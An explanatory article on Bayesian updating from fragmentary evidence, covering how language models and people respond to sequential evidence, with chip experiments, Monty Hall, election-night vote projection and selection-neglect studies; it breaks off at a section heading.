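# How Language Models Update on Evidence That Arrives in Fragments

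## Sequential evidence and the standard for judging an update

Evidence about a question often arrives in pieces. Counties report their votes one after another on election night, companies publish earnings over several weeks, and a patient recalls more symptoms as a conversation goes on. Anyone following the evidence has to decide how much each piece should change their opinion. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to do the same when a user supplies facts a few at a time.

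Medical triage is a typical case. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) splits 100 patient cases into five to eight symptom reports each and gives them to a language model one at a time. Along the way, it asks the model how likely the case is to be an emergency, urgent, a matter for observation, or routine. After two reports, the model has only fragments of the evidence but must still give a probability. The questions are whether it changes its estimate too much or too little, and whether it allows for the possibility that the first reports differ systematically from later ones.

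Answering both questions requires a standard for how large an update should be. Symptom reports lack one because nobody can calculate the exact probability of an emergency given a complaint of chest pain. Researchers therefore often use artificial problems, such as drawing chips from bags or flipping coins, where the correct answer can be calculated.

### Bayes' rule and two bags of chips

Bayes' rule relates three quantities. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. With two rival hypotheses, A and B, the rule is simplest in odds, the ratio of one probability to the other:

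$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{evidence})}{P(B \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid A)}{P(\text{evidence} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the factor in the middle.

Two bags each hold 100 poker chips. Bag A has 70 red chips and 30 blue, and bag B has 30 red and 70 blue. Someone picks a bag by coin toss and draws chips from it blindly, putting each one back before drawing the next. The first three chips are red, red and blue. How likely is it that they came from bag A?

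The prior odds are 1 to 1. A red chip has probability 0.7 if the bag is A and 0.3 if it is B, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3. The first red chip raises the odds on A to 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70. The second multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, giving 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. The blue chip has a likelihood ratio of 3/7, which cancels one red chip and returns the probability to 0.70.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when $p$ is 0.5. Each red chip adds $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, and each blue chip subtracts the same amount. The first red chip raised the probability by 20 points and the second by only 14, although they are equally strong evidence. Most measures of updating use log-odds because equally strong evidence always changes them by the same amount.

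Since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, neither does the final belief:

| Order of draws | After one chip | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red, blue | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| red, blue, red | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| blue, red, red | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The correct final belief depends only on how far one color leads the other. Thirteen red chips and seven blue ones, in any order, justify the same belief as six reds in a row (0.994), which surprises most people. The order does affect the correct belief along the way. A reader who saw a blue chip first was right to say 0.30 at that point, even though later reds justify a higher number.

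All this assumes independent draws in random order. If somebody looks into the bag and shows the red chips first, the order also carries information, and the calculation has to include the reporting rule that determines which fragments arrive and when.

### Overreaction, underreaction and the response ratio

The belief that Bayes' rule gives from the stated prior, the evidence and the reporting rule is the Bayesian benchmark. A reader who moves further than the benchmark overreacts, and one who moves less far underreacts. The response ratio puts a number on this:

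$$\text{response ratio} = \frac{\text{change in the reader's log-odds}}{\text{change in the benchmark's log-odds}}$$

A ratio of 1 is correct, a ratio above 1 is overreaction, a ratio between 0 and 1 is underreaction, and a negative ratio means that the reader updated in the wrong direction. Someone who goes from 0.50 to 0.60 on the first red chip has moved 0.41 in log-odds, compared with 0.85 for the benchmark, which gives a ratio of 0.48. Someone who goes from 0.50 to a probability of 0.85 has a ratio of about 2. In the chip problem, the denominator is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the same benchmark applies to readers who start from different priors.

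The result depends on where in the sequence one measures. Suppose a reader answers 0.85, 0.85 and 0.70 to the sequence red, red, blue. The last answer is exactly right, and the ratio over all three draws is 1. The ratios for the individual draws are 2, 0 and a little over 1. A test that scores only the final answer would miss the errors on the first two draws.

The ratio is undefined when the correct change is zero. If a red and a blue chip arrive together, they cancel, so a reader who moves to 0.60 has overreacted, but computing the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Reporting the difference between the reader's change and the correct change avoids this. Very weak evidence causes a milder problem, because the ratio then mostly measures rounding. With bags of 51 and 49 chips, one red chip should move the belief from 0.50 to 0.51. A reader who rounds to the nearest five points can stay at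 0.50, for a ratio of 0, or go to 0.55, for a ratio of 5.

### Edwards's chip experiments

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his laboratory at the University of Michigan developed the method of showing chips one by one, asking for a probability after each, and comparing the answers with Bayes' rule. Samanta and colleagues say they modeled their study on this work.

*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a report to the US Air Force, describes a task in which students watched points accumulate on a radar-like display and judged which of four hypotheses had produced them. Their estimates were far less certain than the data justified. To test whether the task's difficulty was to blame, the laboratory simplified it to bags of red and blue chips. Five undergraduates each saw 24 sequences of 20 chips and revised their estimate after every chip. When Bayes'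 rule gave a probability above 0.999, they gave one between 0.80 and 0.90. Starting from even odds, that is a response ratio of at most about 0.3.

Edwards called this conservatism. It was regular enough that a simple model fitted most of the students, who behaved as if they raised each likelihood ratio to a power $k$ below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. In logarithms, raising to a power means multiplying by $k$, so $k$ is the same as the response ratio. One could also describe the students as not quite believing the experimenter and treating a bag of 70 and 30 chips as though it held something like 55 and 45.

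Some of this conservatism may have been an artifact of the scale, because probabilities stop at 1 and people may avoid answers near that limit. Edwards's laboratory tested the idea on 15 students in three groups. Those who expressed their probabilities by distributing 100 washers over two pegs had values of $k$ between 0.15 and 0.31. The group that stated odds aloud had a value of 0.31, and the group that set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds had 0.35. The answer format therefore accounted for part of the conservatism, but not most of it. Each group had only five students, and their results varied considerably (one student using the pointer reached 0.76), so the ranking of the two odds formats means little.

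*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that conservatism did not depend on the prior, stayed constant as chips accumulated, and shrank as each chip became less informative. With nearly worthless evidence, the error reversed, and people in the Air Force report usually updated more than Bayes' rule prescribes. A later summary, *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013, an online edition of a chapter written decades earlier), estimates that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should, which corresponds to a response ratio between 0.2 and 0.5. Edwards attributed most of this conservatism to aggregation, meaning that people understand each chip but combine the chips badly.

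### Three ways to read a model's belief

Edwards could ask students for their probabilities, but he had to worry about whether the washers they used to report them affected the answers. The choice of instrument matters at least as much with a language model. A model's "belief" here is a probability, and the term need not imply anything about an inner life. Researchers obtain this probability by asking the model to state a number, looking up the probability it assigns to an answer, or inferring one from its choices.

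Asking for a number is the easiest method, and it works with any model. Its weakness is that models tend to answer at the ends of the scale, which Edwards suspected students of avoiding. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked 15 model configurations how likely a hypothesis was before and after a sentence that strengthened or weakened it, using separate calls for the two answers. A model that begins at 100 percent cannot move up, so it would seem to ignore supporting evidence whatever effect the sentence had. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, answers at the two ends became rarer in every configuration, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. But averaging could introduce another distortion by shrinking the measured movement, in the worst case by nearly 14 points.

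Extreme answers distort the results even more in log-odds, where 0 and 100 percent are infinite. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated human experiments on Bayesian judgment with language models. In one of them, 99.0 percent of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o's answers were infinite, as were 95.6 percent of those from Claude's. An analyst can replace 100 percent with 99 or 99.9 to get a finite figure, but those two values differ by 2.3 in log-odds, nearly three red chips' worth of evidence.

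Reading probabilities from inside the model avoids the round numbers. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Samanta and colleagues asked models to predict the next flip of a coin of unknown bias, with A for heads and B for tails, and used the probability of the letter for heads as the model's belief that the coin would land heads. Models can favor a letter regardless of what it stands for, so the researchers swapped the letters, asked again and averaged the two probabilities for heads.

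In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured the prior, likelihood and posterior from token probabilities. For example, they might compare the probability of "Jane Austen" as a favorite author before and after a remark about a taste for social observers. They then plotted the actual change in log-odds against the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. The slope was below 1 in every model they tested, and between 0.30 and 0.48 in the ten for which they tabulate it. This looks much like Edwards's conservatism, but I would not rely on the resemblance.

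The slope fell as the text of the evidence became less probable, which suggests that the drop reflects a property of the phrases. Imran and colleagues leave open whether token probabilities are the beliefs that guide a model's actions. Phrase length also interferes, since a longer phrase gets a lower probability simply because more token probabilities are multiplied (*If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, 2025).

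A model's choices can be used to check the beliefs it states. If a model accepts a bet that breaks even at a 60 percent chance of winning but refuses one that breaks even at 70 percent, it is acting on a belief between 60 and 70 percent. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used series of such decisions to find the point where a model switches from accepting to refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 stated beliefs that were closer to the ones implied by their choices than Llama 4 did, or Qwen 3.6 without its reasoning mode.

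However, the stakes have to vary across the choices. Asking the same open question many times and counting the answers shows the model's favorite, but almost nothing about how strongly the model prefers it to the alternatives. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to Llama-3.3-70B for a single travel destination produced two different places, while one request for a full distribution produced 35.

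Even in well-designed choice tasks, a model's answers reflect both its beliefs and its preferences. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision. They framed the same decision as a bet, as a probability threshold and as a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet, which could reflect inconsistency or caution about risk. In the strongest models these differences largely disappeared, and a single stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

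Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. If a stated probability contains everything the model has to go on, its decision should not help predict the patient's true diagnosis once that probability is known. The decisions did help, though only slightly in the strongest models. This study examined single decisions on a fixed set of facts. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that a model's stated belief and its move can also disagree during play in a game with hidden information.

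Timing is another source of disagreement. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A token probability taken before any reasoning may therefore differ from a number stated afterward because the model's belief changed in between.

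### One prompt or many turns

Under Bayes' rule, how evidence is divided doesn't change the belief it justifies, so twenty chips should lead a reader to the same belief whether they appear in one list or one at a time. Edwards tested people with both arrangements and found that they were about equally conservative in both.

Evidence given in a single prompt and evidence spread over several turns are different inputs for a language model. In a single prompt, the model reads all the evidence so far in one message and has no record of its earlier answers. Over several turns, each fragment arrives in its own message, with the model's replies in between. Samanta and colleagues ran their coin problem both ways on seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smaller models' beliefs differed visibly between the two formats, and the gap narrowed as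 model size increased.

The researchers then varied how many flips went into each message for Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the model with the largest gap. With one flip per message, the model's belief missed the benchmark by 26 percentage points on average. The error fell to 15 points with ten flips per message and was 18 points with all hundred in one message. The model did not have to count the flips, because the final message always gave the running totals of heads and tails.

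In those trials, the replies between flips were a fixed "Noted." In real conversations, the model writes its own replies and then reads them as part of its input. In the triage cases, Samanta and colleagues compared models that received the symptoms with neutral acknowledgments in between to models that talked with a simulated patient who accurately reported the same symptoms. Conversation lowered the final probability that five of the seven models assigned to the correct level of urgency by 5 to 17 percentage points.

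## When the order of arrival carries information

Suppose someone draws three chips blindly from one of the two bags, looks at them, and shows them one at a time, reds first. The first chip is red. If it were a random draw, it would raise the probability of bag A from 0.50 to 0.70. But under this rule the first chip is red whenever at least one of the three is red, which happens 97 percent of the time with bag A and 66 percent with bag B. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.48 instead of 2.33, and the probability of bag A should rise only to 0.60. A blue first chip would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that all three chips were blue, and the probability of bag A would drop to 0.07.

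If the chips come out red, red, blue, a reader who knows the rule should answer 0.60, 0.78 and 0.70, while one who takes them for random draws will answer 0.70, 0.84 and 0.70. Their answers agree only after the last chip, when none are left to show.

The reporting rule belongs in the likelihood because the reader has observed more than the content of the fragments: these fragments arrived and others did not. For a hypothesis $H$, the full likelihood is

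$$P(\text{seen, pattern} \mid H) = \sum_{\text{unseen}} P(\text{seen, unseen} \mid H) \times P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{seen, unseen})$$

The pattern specifies which pieces have arrived and which are missing. The sum runs over everything the missing pieces could contain, and the last factor is the reporting rule.

### When a reader can ignore the rule

Nobody can work out this sum for every source of news, so it helps to know when the rule makes no difference. The statistician Donald Rubin gave the standard answer in 1976, for studies with missing data. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) restates his condition. Data are missing at random if the probability of the pattern that occurred, given the data already seen, is the same whatever the missing values are. The last factor in the formula is then constant across the sum, so it can be taken outside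 the sum, and it cancels from the likelihood ratio if it is also the same under both hypotheses. These two requirements are enough to justify ignoring the rule, though *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* (2004) notes that they are not strictly necessary.

The name is a little misleading, since the pieces need not arrive at random. Suppose an election office sends its spare staff to whichever county has the closest published count. The order then depends on the results, but only on those everyone can see, so a reader can ignore the order. The condition fails when the order depends on what is still missing. A company that publishes good quarterly results promptly and delays bad ones violates the condition, as does the person who shows the red chips first.

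Seaman and colleagues recount a dispute between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, over a data set with no missing values. Heitjan held that the data were missing at random. Diggle disagreed, because a value could have gone missing for reasons connected with the value itself. Both were right by their own definitions. Heitjan, following Rubin, considered only the pattern of missing values that occurred, while Diggle considered every pattern that could have occurred. Updating a belief requires only Rubin's version, which is why the two readers of the chips agree once they have seen all three.

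A reader can sometimes make the condition hold by keeping track of each piece's type. If officials always count in-person ballots before mail ballots, the order does not depend on how anybody voted, and a forecaster can ignore it by modeling the two types separately. The forecaster can't ignore the order if the model pools them, because it then leaves out how the uncounted ballots differ from the counted ones. Tracking types doesn't help with the company that delays reporting bad quarters, because the delay itself is bad news.

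### Monty Hall

A puzzle based on an American game show is the smallest case in which ignoring the rule gives a wrong answer. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch to door 2.

The host never opens the contestant's door, door 1, or the door with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and he opens door 3 half the time. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so door 2 has a probability of 2/3 and the contestant should switch. Conditioning only on the fact that the car is behind door 1 or door 2 would leave each at 1/2.

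Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is, opens door 3 at random, and happens to reveal a goat. The probability of this is 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the car is equally likely to be behind either. The contestant sees a goat behind door 3 in both versions of the game, and only the reporting rule differs.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, examine the general condition, known as coarsening at random. It extends Rubin's condition to any message that narrows down the possibilities without settling on one. For a message that leaves open a set of possibilities $U$, it requires

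$$P(\text{message} \mid w) = P(\text{message} \mid w') \quad \text{for all } w, w' \text{ in } U$$

In the standard game, the probability of opening door 3 is 1/2 under one of the two remaining possibilities and 1 under the other, so the condition fails. Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely, and that for some sets of messages no reporting rule can satisfy it. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die and announces either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. A roll of 1 always leads to the low message, so the condition requires that a 3 always lead to it too. But a roll of 5 always leads to the high message, so a 3 would also always have to lead to that one. If the announcer tosses a coin when both messages are true, the probability of a 3 after the low message is 1/6, rather than the 1/4 given by treating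 the four numbers as equally likely.

The remedy is to condition on having received the message, which takes some knowledge of the rule. Grünwald and Halpern point out that people often lack this knowledge and may realize only afterward that they needed it. Partial knowledge can be enough, though. If the host opens door 3 with an unknown probability $q$ when the car is behind door 1, the probability of door 1 is $q/(1+q)$, which is between 0 and 1/2. Switching therefore never lowers the contestant's chance of winning, even though the exact odds are unknown.

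### A count that starts with in-person votes

In an election, suppose that in-person ballots make up 60 percent of the vote and officials count them first. Forecasters expect candidate A to take 56 percent of the in-person vote and 38 percent of the mail vote. A's expected share of the total is

$$0.6 \times 56 + 0.4 \times 38 = 48.8$$

A wins 56 percent of the in-person count, and television viewers see a 12-point lead. The forecasters expected this result, so their estimate of A's final share stays at 48.8 percent.

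A count of 59 percent would be a three-point surprise. Whatever made A stronger among in-person voters, such as a late scandal involving the opponent, may also have made A stronger among people who voted by mail. If the mail vote shifts by the same three points, to 41 percent, the final share is

$$0.6 \times 59 + 0.4 \times 41 = 51.8$$

and A wins. If the mail vote does not shift at all, the final share is 50.6 percent. In general, when the mail vote follows a fraction $s$ of the in-person surprise,

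$$\text{expected share} = 48.8 + (0.6 + 0.4\,s) \times \text{surprise}$$

The 0.6 reflects votes that officials have already counted, so doubt about the mail vote shrinks only the part of the update that concerns the votes still to come. The fraction can even be negative. If many of A's supporters have switched from mailing their ballots to voting in person, a strong in-person count comes with a weak mail count, and the right update may be close to zero.

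To turn this into a chance of winning, suppose that the in-person and mail results each have a standard deviation of 3 points around their forecasts, that the errors are normally distributed, and that the 60-40 split is certain. The fraction $s$ is then the correlation between the two errors:

| Correlation | Expected share after a 59% count | A's chance before the count | After a 56% count | After a 59% count |
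|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 34% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 51.6% | 34% | 5% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 32% | 12% | 88% |
| 0 | 50.6% | 29% | 16% | 69% |

In the column for a 56 percent count, A leads by 12 points and A's expected final share is unchanged, but A's chance of winning falls from 32 to 12 percent when the correlation is 0.5. A was behind in the forecast and could win only if the forecast was wrong, and now most of the vote has come in exactly as predicted.

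A reader who takes 59 percent as an estimate of the final result moves from 48.8 to 59, a shift of 10.2 points when the evidence justifies at most 3. This is selection neglect, the error of treating evidence as representative when the reporting rule makes it unrepresentative, and people make it too. Another reader, knowing that in-person votes favor A, ignores the count and stays at 48.8. This reader misses a real surprise and still expects A to lose an election that A will probably win. The evidence is the gap between the count and the forecast for that particular fragment, and neither reader made that comparison.

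### Projecting the uncounted vote

Predicting how a fragment will lean takes detailed knowledge, because early vote counts favor different parties in different places. Pantazi (2026), in *Charted*, found that in every US national election from 2018 to 2024, the House and Senate votes counted by 9 p.m. Eastern time were 4 to 9 percentage points more Republican than the final result. Geography explains most of this gap. Florida counts fast, and at that hour in 2022 it accounted for 40 percent of Senate votes counted nationwide.

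Within states, early counts more often lean Democratic. In 19 states the early count was more Democratic than the final result every year from 2020 to 2024, in nine it was more Republican every year, and 13 had no consistent lean. In Michigan's 2024 Senate race, the Democrat Elissa Slotkin led by 13 points at 9 p.m., trailed by 3 at midnight, and won by less than half a point. Someone who had learned only that early counts lean Republican would have adjusted many of these counts in the wrong direction.

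Broadcasters have tried to predict elections from partial returns since 1952, when CBS used an early computer and a regression model by the statistician Max Woodbury for the presidential election. Fienberg (2011), in *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings*, describes the system that John Tukey's team of statisticians developed for NBC from 1962 onward. The team started from base values derived from past results and political scientists' opinions, then measured how far the early returns had swung from them. For places with few returns, the team applied part of the swing seen elsewhere, which Tukey called "borrowing strength." The statisticians also checked where in the state the early returns came from and whether they looked odd. NBC used these methods through the 1980 election. Tukey never agreed to publish them, so some details may be lost.

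NBC's decision desk still relies on the swing. Trussler (2023), in *How the Decision Desk Works*, explains the method using an invented state whose 15 counties report their votes in 18 updates. The Democrat finishes with 58.2 percent of the vote but has only 27.8 percent after the first update, when just five counties have reported any votes. The raw statewide share does not get near the final result until update 12 or 13.

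The better method compares each county with its own previous result. On average, the five counties are 2.4 points more Democratic than last time, so the projection adds 2.4 points to the previous result in each of the ten counties with no results yet. A county that voted 74.0 percent Democratic last time gets an estimate of 76.4. (Trussler's code subtracts the 2.4 points by mistake, but the error has little effect because the shift is small.) From the first update, the projection is close to the final result. Most of the improvement comes from knowing how the ten counties voted last time, because there is little evidence for the shift at this stage. One county has moved by 11.6 points, based on about 1,150 votes, and the other four have each moved by less than one point.

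Turnout is another difficulty, and Tukey's team found it harder to predict than the candidates' shares. Trussler first guesses that turnout will be 95 percent of the previous election's, but by the twelfth update, the four counties that have finished average 79 percent. Bronner, Johri and Bowers (2020) built a model for *The Washington Post* that handles this by estimating turnout before election night, then revising the estimates for outstanding precincts as others report.

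There are usually no exact figures for the ballots still to come, so the Associated Press has to estimate how many remain and where they are, according to OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024). In an interview with Harvard (2024), a member of the CBS decision desk said the team spent election night in 2020 trying to find out where the absentee ballots were coming from. It eventually built a model of how Democratic or Republican the areas with unreported absentee ballots were. By about 1:30 a.m., this person was sure that Joe Biden had won, days before CBS and other media declared it.

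Treating a county's first votes as typical of that county repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. Trussler gives the example of northeast Philadelphia, whose precincts are the most Republican in the city and would make all of Philadelphia look too Republican if they reported first. The same problem arises when mail and in-person ballots are counted at different times. The NBC desk's solution is to treat a county's mail vote and its in-person vote as two separate counties, although the data were good enough for this in perhaps three states. Even within one type of ballot, the first votes counted can be unrepresentative. Trussler blames Fox News's early call of Arizona in 2020 on the assumption that the remaining Maricopa County ballots of one type would resemble those already counted. Biden did win the state, but narrowly.

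Later models account for the counting order more directly. In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès combine two estimates for a county that has almost finished counting. One predicts the result from the county's past vote, racial composition and education levels, using the pattern in counties that have finished. The other corrects the county's current margin for how margins in that state usually drift as counting ends. They give more weight to the more reliable estimate.

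The model in *Election Night 2026* (Morris, 2026) starts with 40,000 simulated elections and, instead of using running totals, gives more weight to the simulations that agree with the results as they come in. This amounts to applying Bayes' rule to whole outcomes, so a surprise in one race also moves the estimates for related races. Morris projects the uncounted votes by comparing finished counties with their last presidential results. For counties that report a large batch of ballots late, the model relies on the forecast until the batch arrives.

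The margin of error must also account for the order in which results arrive. The textbook formula assumes a random sample, so Trussler reruns the projection on 500 simulated election nights and measures how far off it is at each stage. The typical error falls from 1.6 percentage points after the first update to 0.3 after the seventeenth. For the 2020 election, *The Washington Post* used a method that needs a representative sample to start from. Its modelers lacked one and calibrated the model on 2016 vote tallies (Stanford, 2021). *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) notes that the standard method would work if counties finished in random order, but eastern counties tend to finish before western ones. It proposes widening or narrowing the predicted ranges through the night according to how often recent results have fallen outside them.

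A 2020 election in the Indian state of Bihar suggests how much accuracy a forecast can lose by ignoring the order in which evidence arrives. Officials announce the votes for each seat in rounds. Deb, Roy and Das (2021), in *Modeling a sequence of multinomial data with randomly varying probabilities*, built a model that treats these rounds as if they came in random order. It calls a seat when at least half the votes are in, it is 99.5 percent confident of the winner, and the predicted margin is large enough. The model called 241 of the 243 seats and got 14 wrong, an error rate of nearly 6 percent, although its confidence threshold implied at most 0.5 percent.

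Thirteen of those 14 seats had final margins below 10,000 votes, and the counting order may not explain all of the errors. In the other seat, Baisi, the final margin was 16,312 votes, yet the model picked the wrong winner with nearly 55 percent of the vote counted. When Deb and colleagues repeatedly shuffled Baisi's rounds into random order, the model picked the right winner 99.97 percent of the time.

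### Mexico in 2006

The trend in a running count can also mislead. On the evening of July 2, 2006, Mexico's electoral authority began publishing preliminary presidential election results, updated every five minutes. The conservative Felipe Calderón was ahead of the left-wing Andrés Manuel López Obrador, but Calderón's share was falling and López Obrador's was rising. In *On the reliability of voting processes*, Báez, Hernández-Saldaña and Méndez-Sánchez describe how the two lines on the graph seemed about to cross. Scientists and members of the public started recording the figures as they appeared. At around 3 a.m., with about 70 percent of the polling-station certificates processed, López Obrador's share began to fall. The lines never crossed, and many people suspected fraud.

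Extending the trend would have made sense only if the later certificates came from the same kinds of places as the earlier ones, but polling stations in better-off areas reported early, probably because of better transport or faster counting. The third-place party, the PRI, gained ground in the last 30 percent of the certificates, which lowered the other parties' shares.

To check whether the turn was unique to the presidential race, Báez and colleagues looked at the same day's votes for both houses of Congress. The PRI recovered at about the same point in both, and the 2000 presidential election had a similar pattern. The leading parties' shares did not appear to cross in the congressional races because they were further apart. The similar patterns make the turn weak evidence of fraud, since an honest count would probably have had one too. The comparison cannot rule out fraud that affected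 every race, and Báez and colleagues say that the absence of widespread fraud does not mean the absence of irregularities.

### Two early leads in Texas

In the first results on the night of the March 2026 U.S. Senate primaries in Texas, John Cornyn led the Republican count and Jasmine Crockett led the Democratic count, each by 8.6 points. Cornyn stayed ahead, but Crockett later fell behind.

Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas* tells the story from the point of view of two political scientists who bet on the results in prediction markets. People in these markets buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20 percent. Before the count, market prices implied an 82 percent chance that Cornyn's rival Ken Paxton would win the nomination, although the two were nearly level in polls.

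When the first results put Cornyn ahead, prices for the margin of victory barely moved. Traders apparently assumed that Cornyn's counties had reported first and that Paxton's strongholds would wipe out the lead. The political scientists used a statistical model to compare the returns with past results and demographics and estimate the missing votes. It pointed to a narrow Cornyn win, so they bought the contract for a margin of 0 to 3 points at 20 cents. Over two hours, large batches from Montgomery County, where Paxton led by 35 points, cut Cornyn's lead to 2.6 points. Then Dallas and Travis counties reported strong results for Cornyn, who finished first by about 1.2 points.

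The other traders were right that the early count overstated Cornyn's lead, which shrank by more than seven points, but they wrongly assumed it would disappear. The same assumption would have been correct in the Democratic race. Crockett's lead came mostly from early returns in Fort Bend County. Travis County then reported 136,000 votes, which favored James Talarico by 53 points, and he won by a margin within the model's predicted range of 6 to 9 points. A similar reversal had happened in Texas in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. Bernie Sanders led the count for the first half of the night, but *The Washington Post*'s model had already detected Biden's advantage among the uncounted ballots, according to Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020).

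Dismissing every early lead is therefore as much of an error as believing every one. Leads often shrink without vanishing. Pantazi notes that in 2020 the Republican senator Susan Collins of Maine led by 18 points with 16 percent of the vote counted and won by 9. Whether a lead will last depends on which places have reported and how their results compare with what was expected there. It can't be judged from the lead's size, as the two 8.6-point leads in Texas show.

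The political scientists also set autonomous AI agents to work on the same markets. Several agents did research independently, a supervising agent reconciled their estimates, and a final step corrected for language models' tendency to hedge toward 50 percent. By Free Systems' account, the agents deliberated for so long that the opportunity had usually passed before they recommended a trade. Some of their reasoning was far-fetched. They speculated that a Paxton win would prolong a government shutdown, and one argued that a Democratic nomination in Texas was a reason to bet on Donald Trump's impeachment. AI was more useful for programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built the live dashboard for the humans' model in an hour or two.

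This is the traders' own account, and they report a 24 percent return for the night. People who lose money on such experiments have less reason to write about them. The traders' previous attempt, in November 2025, had mixed results. Free Systems also gives no record of the agents' probabilities as each batch of votes came in, and a test of how models handle missing evidence would need one. The agents were slow and sometimes reasoned badly, but we can't tell whether they misread the early counts.

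## How people and markets misread early results

People often misread partial evidence even when they know exactly how it reaches them. Economists have shown this in laboratory experiments, where they set the reporting rule, explain it to the participants and pay them for accurate answers. Stock prices show a related pattern, though its cause is harder to establish. None of these studies tests language models, but they describe two errors that researchers should test for in models.

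Edwards's bags of chips can illustrate both errors. If someone is showing the red chips first and a reader takes the first one for a random draw, the reader commits selection neglect. If someone draws a single red chip and shows it to two friends, who each tell the reader about it, the correct probability of bag A is 0.70, but a reader who thinks there were two red chips says 0.84. This is correlation neglect, which means treating pieces of evidence that share a source or cause as if they were independent.

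People can easily make both errors on election night, because the first counties to report may differ from the rest and each new running total includes the votes in the previous one.

### Numbers that stay hidden

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested selection neglect on participants at the University of Bonn. In each round, a computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to show at least three. After a high guess, any number that stayed hidden had to be 50, 70 or 90, so its expected value was 70. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

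In one round, participants saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two more numbers were hidden, and including them at 70 each lowers the correct estimate to 110. Participants answered 119.4 on average. A control group that saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one answered 109.8 on average. The control group could do the arithmetic, so the other participants' error came from how they handled the hidden numbers.

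Enke measures the error by how far an answer lies between the correct one and the one that ignores everything hidden:

$$\text{neglect} = \frac{\text{answer} - \text{correct answer}}{\text{naive answer} - \text{correct answer}}$$

A value of 0 is correct, and a value of 1 means the participant simply averaged the visible numbers. The average answer had a value of 0.47 in this round and 0.49 over all eight rounds.

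Few people corrected for about half of the problem, despite that figure. Enke estimated the value that best described each person's answers, and it was exactly 0 or exactly 1 for 60 percent of participants. Many people were inconsistent from round to round, but among the roughly half who followed a stable strategy, 87 percent corrected either fully or not at all.

Enke then tried to find out why so many people made no correction. They might have noticed that numbers were missing but not known how to correct for them, or they might not have thought about the missing numbers at all. One version of the experiment removed the selection problem by showing participants four of eight numbers, chosen at random, and asking them to estimate the average of all eight. The hidden four had an expected value of 100 each, so visible numbers averaging 130 would justify an estimate of 115. Many participants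 still gave the average of the numbers they could see, and the error was about as common as before. The problem is therefore broader than selection neglect, because people who ignore hidden evidence will go wrong whenever it differs from what they can see, even if what they see was chosen at random.

Two further tests support this interpretation. In one, Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, using values such as 104, 128 and 136 instead of 130. The hidden numbers were all still 70, so correcting for them was no harder than before, but neglect rose by 0.2 to 0.3, presumably because the arithmetic took up people's attention. In the other, a note on the screen reminded participants of the numbers they could not see, and neglect fell by about half.

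Feedback didn't help. One group practiced on six tasks and learned the true average after each, but did no better afterward than people who hadn't practiced. Someone who estimates 120 and then learns that the true average is 97 can tell from this that they were wrong, but not that they forgot something.

People who remember that evidence is missing can still adjust for it badly. Traders betting on the Texas primaries were well aware of the uncounted votes, but in the Republican race they overcorrected for them.

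### Several reports from one source

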